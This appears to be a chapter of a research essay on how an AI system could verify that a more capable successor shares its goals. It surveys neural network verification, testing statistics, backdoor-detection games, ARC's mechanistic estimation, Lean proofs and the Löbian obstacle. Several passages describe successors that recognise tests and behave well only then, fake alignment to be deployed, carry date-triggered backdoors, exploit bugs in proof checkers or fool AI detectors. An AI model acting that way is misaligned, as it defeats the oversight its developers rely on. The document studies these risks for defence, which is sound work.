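Even a goal written as a separate formula may lose its meaning in a more capable system. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the model it uses to describe its surroundings. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

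De Blanc considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looks for a translation between the two models that allows each to predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible. The best result from ten computer searches matches the ends with the ends and the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third. The new middle position has no counterpart, so the translation divides it almost equally between the old second and third. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other position has a value of 0, so the goal carries over as one would expect.

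Suppose, however, that the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left. The same translation values the new second position at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the method of matching, and the old goal gives no reason to prefer it to 1 or 0. A proof could establish that a successor applies the translation correctly, but not that the 0.5 is faithful to the predecessor's goals, because those goals don't specify a value for a position the predecessor did not know existed.

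De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. An agent would not need the method if it defined its goal in terms of its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because they are only a stand-in for the state of the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate them.

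A predecessor that is a neural network will return a verdict on any input in the right format, so the condition "judges as I do" is precisely defined even for inputs on which its verdicts are meaningless. Someone also has to describe each new situation in terms the predecessor can read, and often only the successor will understand the situation well enough to describe it. The successor could omit a fact that would have changed the verdict, and the proof that the predecessor approves would still be correct. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible where the predecessor's concepts still apply, but much of a more capable successor's value lies in work that goes beyond those concepts.

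## Inspecting a trained network that offers no proof

A successor built today would probably be a trained neural network, which does not come with proofs about its behaviour. Even without a proof, the predecessor may have the successor's weights. If so, it can run the successor on any input, read every intermediate number and see what changes when it alters a part. We can see most clearly how much this access can establish by looking at properties much simpler than good goals, such as "for every sensor reading in this range, the output stays below 1.5".

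### Proving simple properties of a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so each ReLU is either on or off. If the verifier knew which were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and she could quickly check whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to check one by one.

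Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a rule-breaking input is NP-complete. This makes it equivalent to many other problems in NP, such as finding a given number of people who are all friends with one another. The proof works because a network can represent a 3-SAT formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 only when all three are 0, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, such as ½, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is positive for these and 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so the rule can exclude them by counting an input as rule-breaking only if this expression is 0 for every variable. The network then has a rule-breaking input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The predecessor wants to confirm that no input breaks the rule.

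Trained networks do not usually encode hard formulas, so practical verifiers can do better than the worst case. Many of them calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simple bound on the output is 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, one of the two terms is always 0, and the bound falls to 1. Every further split can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues' solver delays splitting as long as possible, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that its running time can still be exponential.

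They tried the solver on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks have 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size that earlier tools could analyse. Verifiers have since competed every year on standard problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year, on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered in 2026 and that a tool called α,β-CROWN came first. The 2026 problems still included the aircraft networks, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly a seven-thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model.

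These tools are further from meeting the predecessor's needs than the number of weights suggests. In a typical problem, the tool has to prove that the network's answer stays the same when any or all of the pixels in one image change by less than a set amount. The proof covers a vast number of images, but all of them are nearly identical to the original. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

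The competition's scoring also reflects the difference between NP and coNP. The organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that violates the property, which the organisers can run through the network. If the tool doesn't produce one, they accept the other tool's report that the property holds, without checking a certificate for it. Rounding can also undermine a correct proof, because an input very close to the boundary can violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

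Since 2026, the format for stating problems has allowed properties that involve several networks, so a predecessor could in principle write "the successor's verdict is the same as mine" as a problem for these tools. Nothing in the results suggests that the tools could solve it for two large language models.

### What clean tests can establish

If the predecessor can't obtain a proof, it can run tests. A successor that fails independently with probability p on each use passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

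After 10,000 tests without a failure, the predecessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the successor a hundred million times a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The tests are even less useful for detecting rarer failures. A successor that fails once in a million uses would fail about a hundred times a day, but it would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so passing barely distinguishes it from one that never fails.

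The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the successor will work in. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

The assumption fails if the successor recognises every test and behaves well during it, because any number of clean tests is then compatible with any failure rate in real use. If the successor mistakes 1% of tests for real use, only about 100 of the 10,000 tests are informative, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. To make this correction, the predecessor would have to know how often the successor makes that mistake, and it would be estimating this for a system more perceptive than itself.

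The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, expects this problem in practice. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, asserts without giving data that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. It adds that a system with an ambitious long-term goal might look better aligned than one that seeks only short-term rewards, because it would do whatever the evaluation called for to get widely deployed.

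Reading a network's weights is not always enough to verify its goals, because cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, hidden behaviour can be infeasible to detect even with full access to the network. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide behaviour this well, but a predecessor has less reason to rely on this if it receives its successor from another AI.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

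A defender may do better by judging one input at a time than by judging the whole network in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, using a game between an attacker and a defender about backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. Both players know which class of functions the game uses, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and every function in the class outputs 0 or 1.

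1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

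The random draw is essential. If the attacker could pick f after seeing the trigger, it could start with a function that already had an oddity at the trigger and produce f* by removing that oddity. The defender could not then tell an original from an altered version.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions of the form "1 if x is at least t, otherwise 0" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them answers 1 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest chance of losing that the defender can guarantee is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to a limit of one half, which is the chance of losing by random guessing.

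A rarer change is easier to catch. The defender takes a fairly small random sample of inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns a new function from those labels. It repeats this with fresh samples, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input. If the vote differs from the output of the function it received, the defender reports a backdoor. Suppose the attacker changed one input in a million and the VC dimension is 100. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has only about an 18% chance of containing a changed one, so most of the learned functions are trained without any changed inputs. With enough votes, the defender wins about 99.8% of the time.

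This guarantee is much weaker for large networks, because their VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, the theorem gives no guarantee against a change that affects one input in a million. The general learning method in the proof also takes exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can still win for any class of functions it can learn in polynomial time. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, it cannot do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include neural networks.

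A defender can sometimes avoid learning, for example when the functions are decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or to a leaf with the final answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf 30 questions deep with probability 2⁻³⁰. If f and f* disagree on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 questions deep in one of the two trees. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep. So the defender only has to follow the given input through the given tree and flag it if the leaf is at least 30 questions deep.

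Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function arrives at its answer. Such defences are hard to extend to more complicated functions. For example, Thomas Read found a logical formula that misbehaves on a single input although none of its parts ever receives an unusual combination of inputs. The natural approach of looking for a part that receives such a combination therefore fails on this formula.

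The game is meant to resemble a successor that cooperates during training and stops when it detects that training is over. The match is imperfect because the attacker has to work with a random trigger, while the situations in which a badly trained successor misbehaves are not random. The voting defence also relies on learning, and a similar learning process may have produced the misbehaviour. However, a predecessor may have a complete record of the training, and the attacker's disguise in the circuit theorem fails against a defender who knows how the attacker made it. Even a successful defence judges only single inputs, so the predecessor would have to keep checking endlessly, as it would when verifying outputs.

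### A short explanation for every surprising property

To make a claim about all inputs at once, the predecessor would need to understand why the network behaves as it does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has argued that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

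The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate's output determines its input. Such a circuit C maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits nevertheless have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

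The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice works much like an NP certificate. Completeness is as strong as in NP, because every circuit with the property has advice that works. Such advice would be remarkable, since P is a claim about every one of 2²ⁿ inputs.

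Property P can also express the predecessor's question of whether the successor ever misbehaves. Suppose a circuit D outputs 1 if the successor misbehaves on the n-bit input x, and 0 otherwise. We can use D to build a reversible circuit that takes x and two more blocks of n bits as input. The new circuit leaves every bit unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of the last block if D(x) = 0. If the last block starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros only if the successor misbehaves on x. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when the successor never misbehaves.

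If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. The conjecture avoids this by requiring V to reject only nearly all random circuits. V may therefore accept false claims about particular circuits, including one built from a successor, since that circuit is not random.

ARC gives an example of a false claim that V would probably accept. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate as before, it has the property with probability 1/e, or about 37%. V has to accept every circuit that has the property, and since nothing visible distinguishes these from the rest, it would presumably accept the other 63% as well. A predecessor that relied on such advice would know that the successor's structure makes good behaviour plausible, but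 it would not have a proof of good behaviour.

A proof of the conjecture is also unlikely. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by pure chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

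### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on the more practical goal of using explanations to estimate how often a network fails, at least as accurately as random testing would with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the risk. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

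ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, an estimate based on sampling would be that it probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100, unless there is a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. A successor's good behavior in tests would therefore not, alone, count as evidence that it behaves well in other situations.

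The explanation could be as long as the network and as hard for people to read, because an algorithm rather than a person would use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build it up during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. The explanation resembles an NP certificate, except that the algorithm does not have to check whether the explanation is correct, and ARC argues that in some cases it could not. If an untrusted successor or designer supplied the explanation, the predecessor would therefore have no soundness guarantee, so it would have to produce the explanation itself or get it from someone it trusts.

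The best results so far are for networks with random weights. The post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method that carries averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%. The paper behind the post, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation procedure if it also receives the training history. The method currently requires random weights. It also breaks down as networks get deeper, according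 to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve such methods.

Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. For the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, researchers trained small networks on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. They calculated from one network's ten weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which closely matched tests. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they could not explain the 95.3% accuracy of a 432-weight network well enough to compete with estimating it by sampling.

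*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. *Returning to ARC* treats the programme as two bets, that good explanations exist and that finding them is practical. Its author thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than a 50% chance. The post gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

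Even if ARC's scheme succeeded, the predecessor would still have to define what counts as a failure. In the scheme, a detector made of other AI systems decides which outputs are catastrophic. A more capable successor might fool this detector, as it might fool any AI judge. ARC has ideas for dealing with this but has recently spent little time on what a system should be aligned to.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, argues that every explanation has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in ordinary text. If an explanation could also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it would explain nothing about why the model behaves well, and deception could go unnoticed. In a 2026 reply, ARC proposed taking only facts about the data as given and explaining everything the network computes. ARC also prefers the simplest facts, which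 counts against assuming the model's good behaviour, because a statement of that behaviour is about as complicated as the model. ARC has not yet tested whether separating the data from the computation in this way works.

According to the same reply, an AI that builds another AI would be as uncertain as people are about whether the new system is aligned. ARC would offer that AI the same techniques it offers human researchers, without promising that they will work for every later generation. Those techniques depend on observing the training, so having the finished weights may not be enough. The predecessor would have to train its successor itself or obtain a trustworthy record of how someone else trained it.

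## Building a successor that comes with a proof

A predecessor that designs its own successor can accept only designs that come with a proof, rather than having to judge whatever a training run produces. Christiano suggested a similar policy for delegated work. Rice's theorem does not rule this out. Whether it is practical depends on premise 4, that someone can produce the proof with a feasible amount of work. Until recently this premise was an obvious weak point, because proofs about ordinary software took experts years.

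### Code that carries its own proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula published proof-carrying code, a method for safely running software from strangers. The host, the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host then derives a formula from the program's instructions and checks that the supplier has proved exactly that formula, which can be true only if the program is safe.

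Suppose the policy allows a program to read only memory cells 0 to 99, and the program adds up those cells in a loop with a counter i. Whenever the program reaches the instruction "read cell i", i must be between 0 and 99. The supplier proves this by showing that i starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time, and the loop stops before i reaches 100. The host can confirm this from the instructions without running the program. If someone changes the loop's limit to 200 on the way to the host, the host derives a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove.

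The supplier constructs the proof, which is harder than checking it. In 1996 Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages a computer lets through. The host took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check each proof, and could then run the filter at full speed with no further checks.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this to powerful AI. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, write them as proof-carrying code and find the proofs. People would control the specification, with AI help, and special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language that covers ordinary mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood, so people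 could rely on its proofs without trusting the system.

Safety is harder to specify and prove when it depends on the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But they also want machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety before they operate. Someone would then have to define which molecules harm people and model the human body well enough to rule out harm. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in 2024, arguing that formal proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as someone's model of it is correct.

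Even a claim about a computer's memory depends on such a model. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells could change the contents of neighbouring rows. On one of these chips, a program with a valid proof that it never alters a certain cell could still alter it. Tegmark and Omohundro would demand proofs about the hardware too, but those would start from a model of the chip. They believe people can model physical and even social systems precisely. That seems far more plausible for a chip than for a society, and a successor with broad powers would act on both.

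### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Between September and November 2026, AI systems wrote three enormous proofs in Lean, the language of the VP ≠ VNP proofs. They are the best evidence so far that a small checker can check the work of a very strong prover.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, proved that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. As Aaronson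 (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √n.

| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Time to produce | Where the argument came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Published human proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | Published human proof, with one argument replaced |
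| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | Months | New |

Claude followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *FLT* (Xena, 2026). The classification project also followed the literature, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to work around a problem in one published argument. These two projects show that AI can put a known proof into checkable form in days or weeks. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence for premise 2, because nobody had proved it in 167 years.

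No one could have checked the new proof by reading it, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

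The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The exported proof filled 61.6 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude to the proof.

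Even a simple checking program can need a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, he ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He had no reason to suspect Anthropic, but a dishonest prover would want to supply the machine that checks its proof. A predecessor should therefore use hardware that its successor cannot influence. In the Riemann case, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking all 175,187 files himself on university servers. He published the scripts so that others could repeat the check.

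The proof was also much longer than necessary. Five days after Alpöge's release, a group from Anthropic working with Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. A predecessor with little memory could ask its successor for a shorter proof before giving up on a long one.

### What remains for people to check

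Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, as Szeider did for 3-SAT. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

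This comparison was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement before the proof existed, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. A predecessor should likewise settle its specification before it asks a successor for a proof.

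The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because its statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its most irregular groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in a definition would have made the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. That reasoning works for a theorem mathematicians already believed, but it is much less reassuring for a new claim about a successor's goals, where a mistake in a definition might make the claim trivial and therefore easier to prove.

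Sometimes the mismatch is obvious on inspection. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

The checker needs to be examined too. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check each step of a proof, so an error in the kernel can cast doubt on every theorem Lean accepts. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the supposed proof relied on a bug in the kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

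The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to run several independently written checkers, on the assumption that they will not share the bug. This is not enough against an adversary. A capable successor could look for a different flaw in each checker and exploit them all in one proof. The Lean (2026) release notes report that a separate checker, nanoda, did not have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both.

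A checker that has itself been proved sound gives better protection. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner built one, con-leche, after the summer's bugs. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it needed only 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the Riemann hypothesis result. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the flaws that remained. He saw no sign that one had, and noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

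If the checker is correct, this kind of proof gives the predecessor very strong soundness. The successor has no random number to predict or code to break, so its knowledge of cryptography does not matter.

### Proofs about ordinary software

AI systems have also begun to prove theorems about programs in large numbers. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude generalized these tests into the claim that the program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, then proved that claim.

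EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the program will exit normally from 239 starting points in the libraries, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language similar to Lean. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

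Each of these proofs makes a claim about every possible input, and there are far too many inputs for the general methods to handle. An input of 64 megabytes has about half a billion bits, so each proof covers more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. In sum-check, even 300 bits are too many for an honest prover unless it finds a shortcut. Claude could succeed because people write software with a structure that makes the cases alike, as in the small example of the counter that is always even. For programs like these, premise 4 now holds.

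"Does not crash" means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. But a library can meet this specification and still give wrong answers. The proofs also assume a particular model of the processor and the Linux operating system, so a milder form of Dickson's objection still applies.

The larger difficulty for a successor is that a trained network lacks this kind of structure, or at least nobody can find it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center could not adequately explain a network with 432 weights. Tegmark and Omohundro, who expected this difficulty, think the inner workings of language models are too messy for formal verification. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code. The new proofs would be very encouraging if this worked for everything a successor has to do, but people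 use large networks for abilities that programmers never managed to write as ordinary code, such as understanding a vague request.

### Models that prove their own answers

The self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum avoid this difficulty because their proofs are about each answer, not the network. Amit and colleagues trained such a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. With each answer, the model has to supply two multipliers that let the verifier confirm it. For 240 and 46, the answer is 2 and the multipliers are −9 and 47, since −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2.

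The experiments used a small language model of about six million weights. When trained only to give answers, it was right more than 99% of the time but gave no proofs. When trained on examples that included accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof for about 60% of inputs. Further training, which reinforced the model's own proofs when the verifier accepted them, raised this to about 78%. The best result, about 96%, came from training on examples that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

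Training affects only completeness, because soundness comes from the verifier's arithmetic. A predecessor could use a successor like this for any task with a suitable verifier, but would lose the answers the successor cannot prove, about one in 25 in the best run. The predecessor would learn nothing about the successor's goals. Learning from the verifier's feedback also fails if the model never produces an acceptable proof, because the training then has nothing to reinforce.

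### A compiler that improves itself

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes testing these ideas on compilers, which have helped improve themselves for decades. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers can translate their own source code, so a compiler that produces faster programs can also produce a faster version of itself.

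Such a chain can pass along a hidden flaw, and a chain of AI successors might do the same. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984 how this could happen with compilers. Someone changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and adds the whole change whenever it compiles a new compiler. They compile it once, then delete the change from the source code. Each compiler still passes the change to the next, but nobody reading the source code would find it.

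A verified compiler comes with a proof that every program it produces behaves exactly as its source code prescribes. Thompson's compiler could not have such a proof. When a verified compiler compiles its own source code, the proof guarantees that the next version behaves as that code prescribes, so the proof applies to the next version too. By induction, the original proof is enough for every later version. CakeML, a verified compiler, already compiles itself.

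The chain is safe partly because little changes from one version to the next. If a compiler always makes the same choices, compiling its source code a second time gives the same program as the first. It can keep improving if it searches among many translations, because a faster version can search further in the same time. The proposed compiler therefore searches widely, using many processors at once. Even then, each version would do the same job as the last, only better. A successor is usually needed for jobs its predecessor cannot do, and for those there is no source code to compare the results with.

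According to the proposal, a specification of correct behaviour can also omit something important. Suppose an e-mail server must show an employee his messages, in any order. It could meet this specification but choose an order that depends on his boss's inbox, and so leak the boss's secrets. If the order is fixed, the server's response time may leak them instead. So requiring that "nobody gets in without valid credentials", which Tegmark and Omohundro thought easy to specify, would not by itself keep the data private.

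### The Löbian obstacle

The compiler's correctness proof works because the compiler translates programs and does not judge which actions are good. A successor that uses proofs to judge actions raises another problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

Suppose the predecessor reasons in a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and acts only when it has proved in T that the action is good. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before building it, the predecessor must prove in T that everything the successor does will be good.

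1. The successor acts only if it has a proof in T that the action is good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is good.

The predecessor can establish line 1 by examining the successor's program, but line 2 is a problem. If T proved line 2, it would also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to proving that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

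For a particular action, the predecessor needs to prove only "if T proves that this action is good, then it is good". But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ.

1. By Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. Anyone with a proof of L in T could turn it into a proof of φ. T can verify this, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
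3. Combined with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can confirm that it has proved L, and together with step 3 this yields φ.

If φ is "this action is good", the predecessor can vouch in advance for the successor's judgement only where it could prove the action good by itself. It would have no grounds for trusting a proof it could not find, and finding such proofs is the reason for building the successor. More computing power or a cleverer prover would not help, because the theorem the predecessor needs cannot be proved in T.

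Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss ways round this, one of which is to give the predecessor a stronger formal system than its successor. Let T₁ consist of T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. A predecessor that reasons in T₁₀ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₉. The proof behind con-leche similarly justifies trust in Lean from assumptions outside Lean's own logic, which a sceptic has to accept first. But each generation has weaker axioms than the one before, and a system that reasons in T₀ can approve no further successor this way. A designer could start at T with a subscript of a trillion, so the chain need not end soon, but this is still an awkward way to build ever more capable systems.

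Fallenstein suggested another approach, which replaces the falling number with an unspecified constant κ. Every generation can then use the same axioms, and the predecessor trusts its successor's conclusions with κ − 1 in place of κ. This works only for goals stated so that replacing κ with κ − 1 does no harm.

Fallenstein and Soares, who reviewed this work in 2015, also describe a problem that can arise if a system does trust itself completely. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. Today it proves that its future self will make sure someone presses the button, so it leaves the job for tomorrow. Tomorrow it reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A good solution has to allow enough trust for the agent to delegate, but not so much that it puts the task off forever.

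They doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. A predecessor that is merely very confident in its axioms, as mathematicians are in theirs, could accept line 2 as a reasonable belief and build the successor. The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for proving a whole chain safe from the inside, but a weaker reason to think that no sensible predecessor would ever build a successor.

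### Proving one proposal at a time

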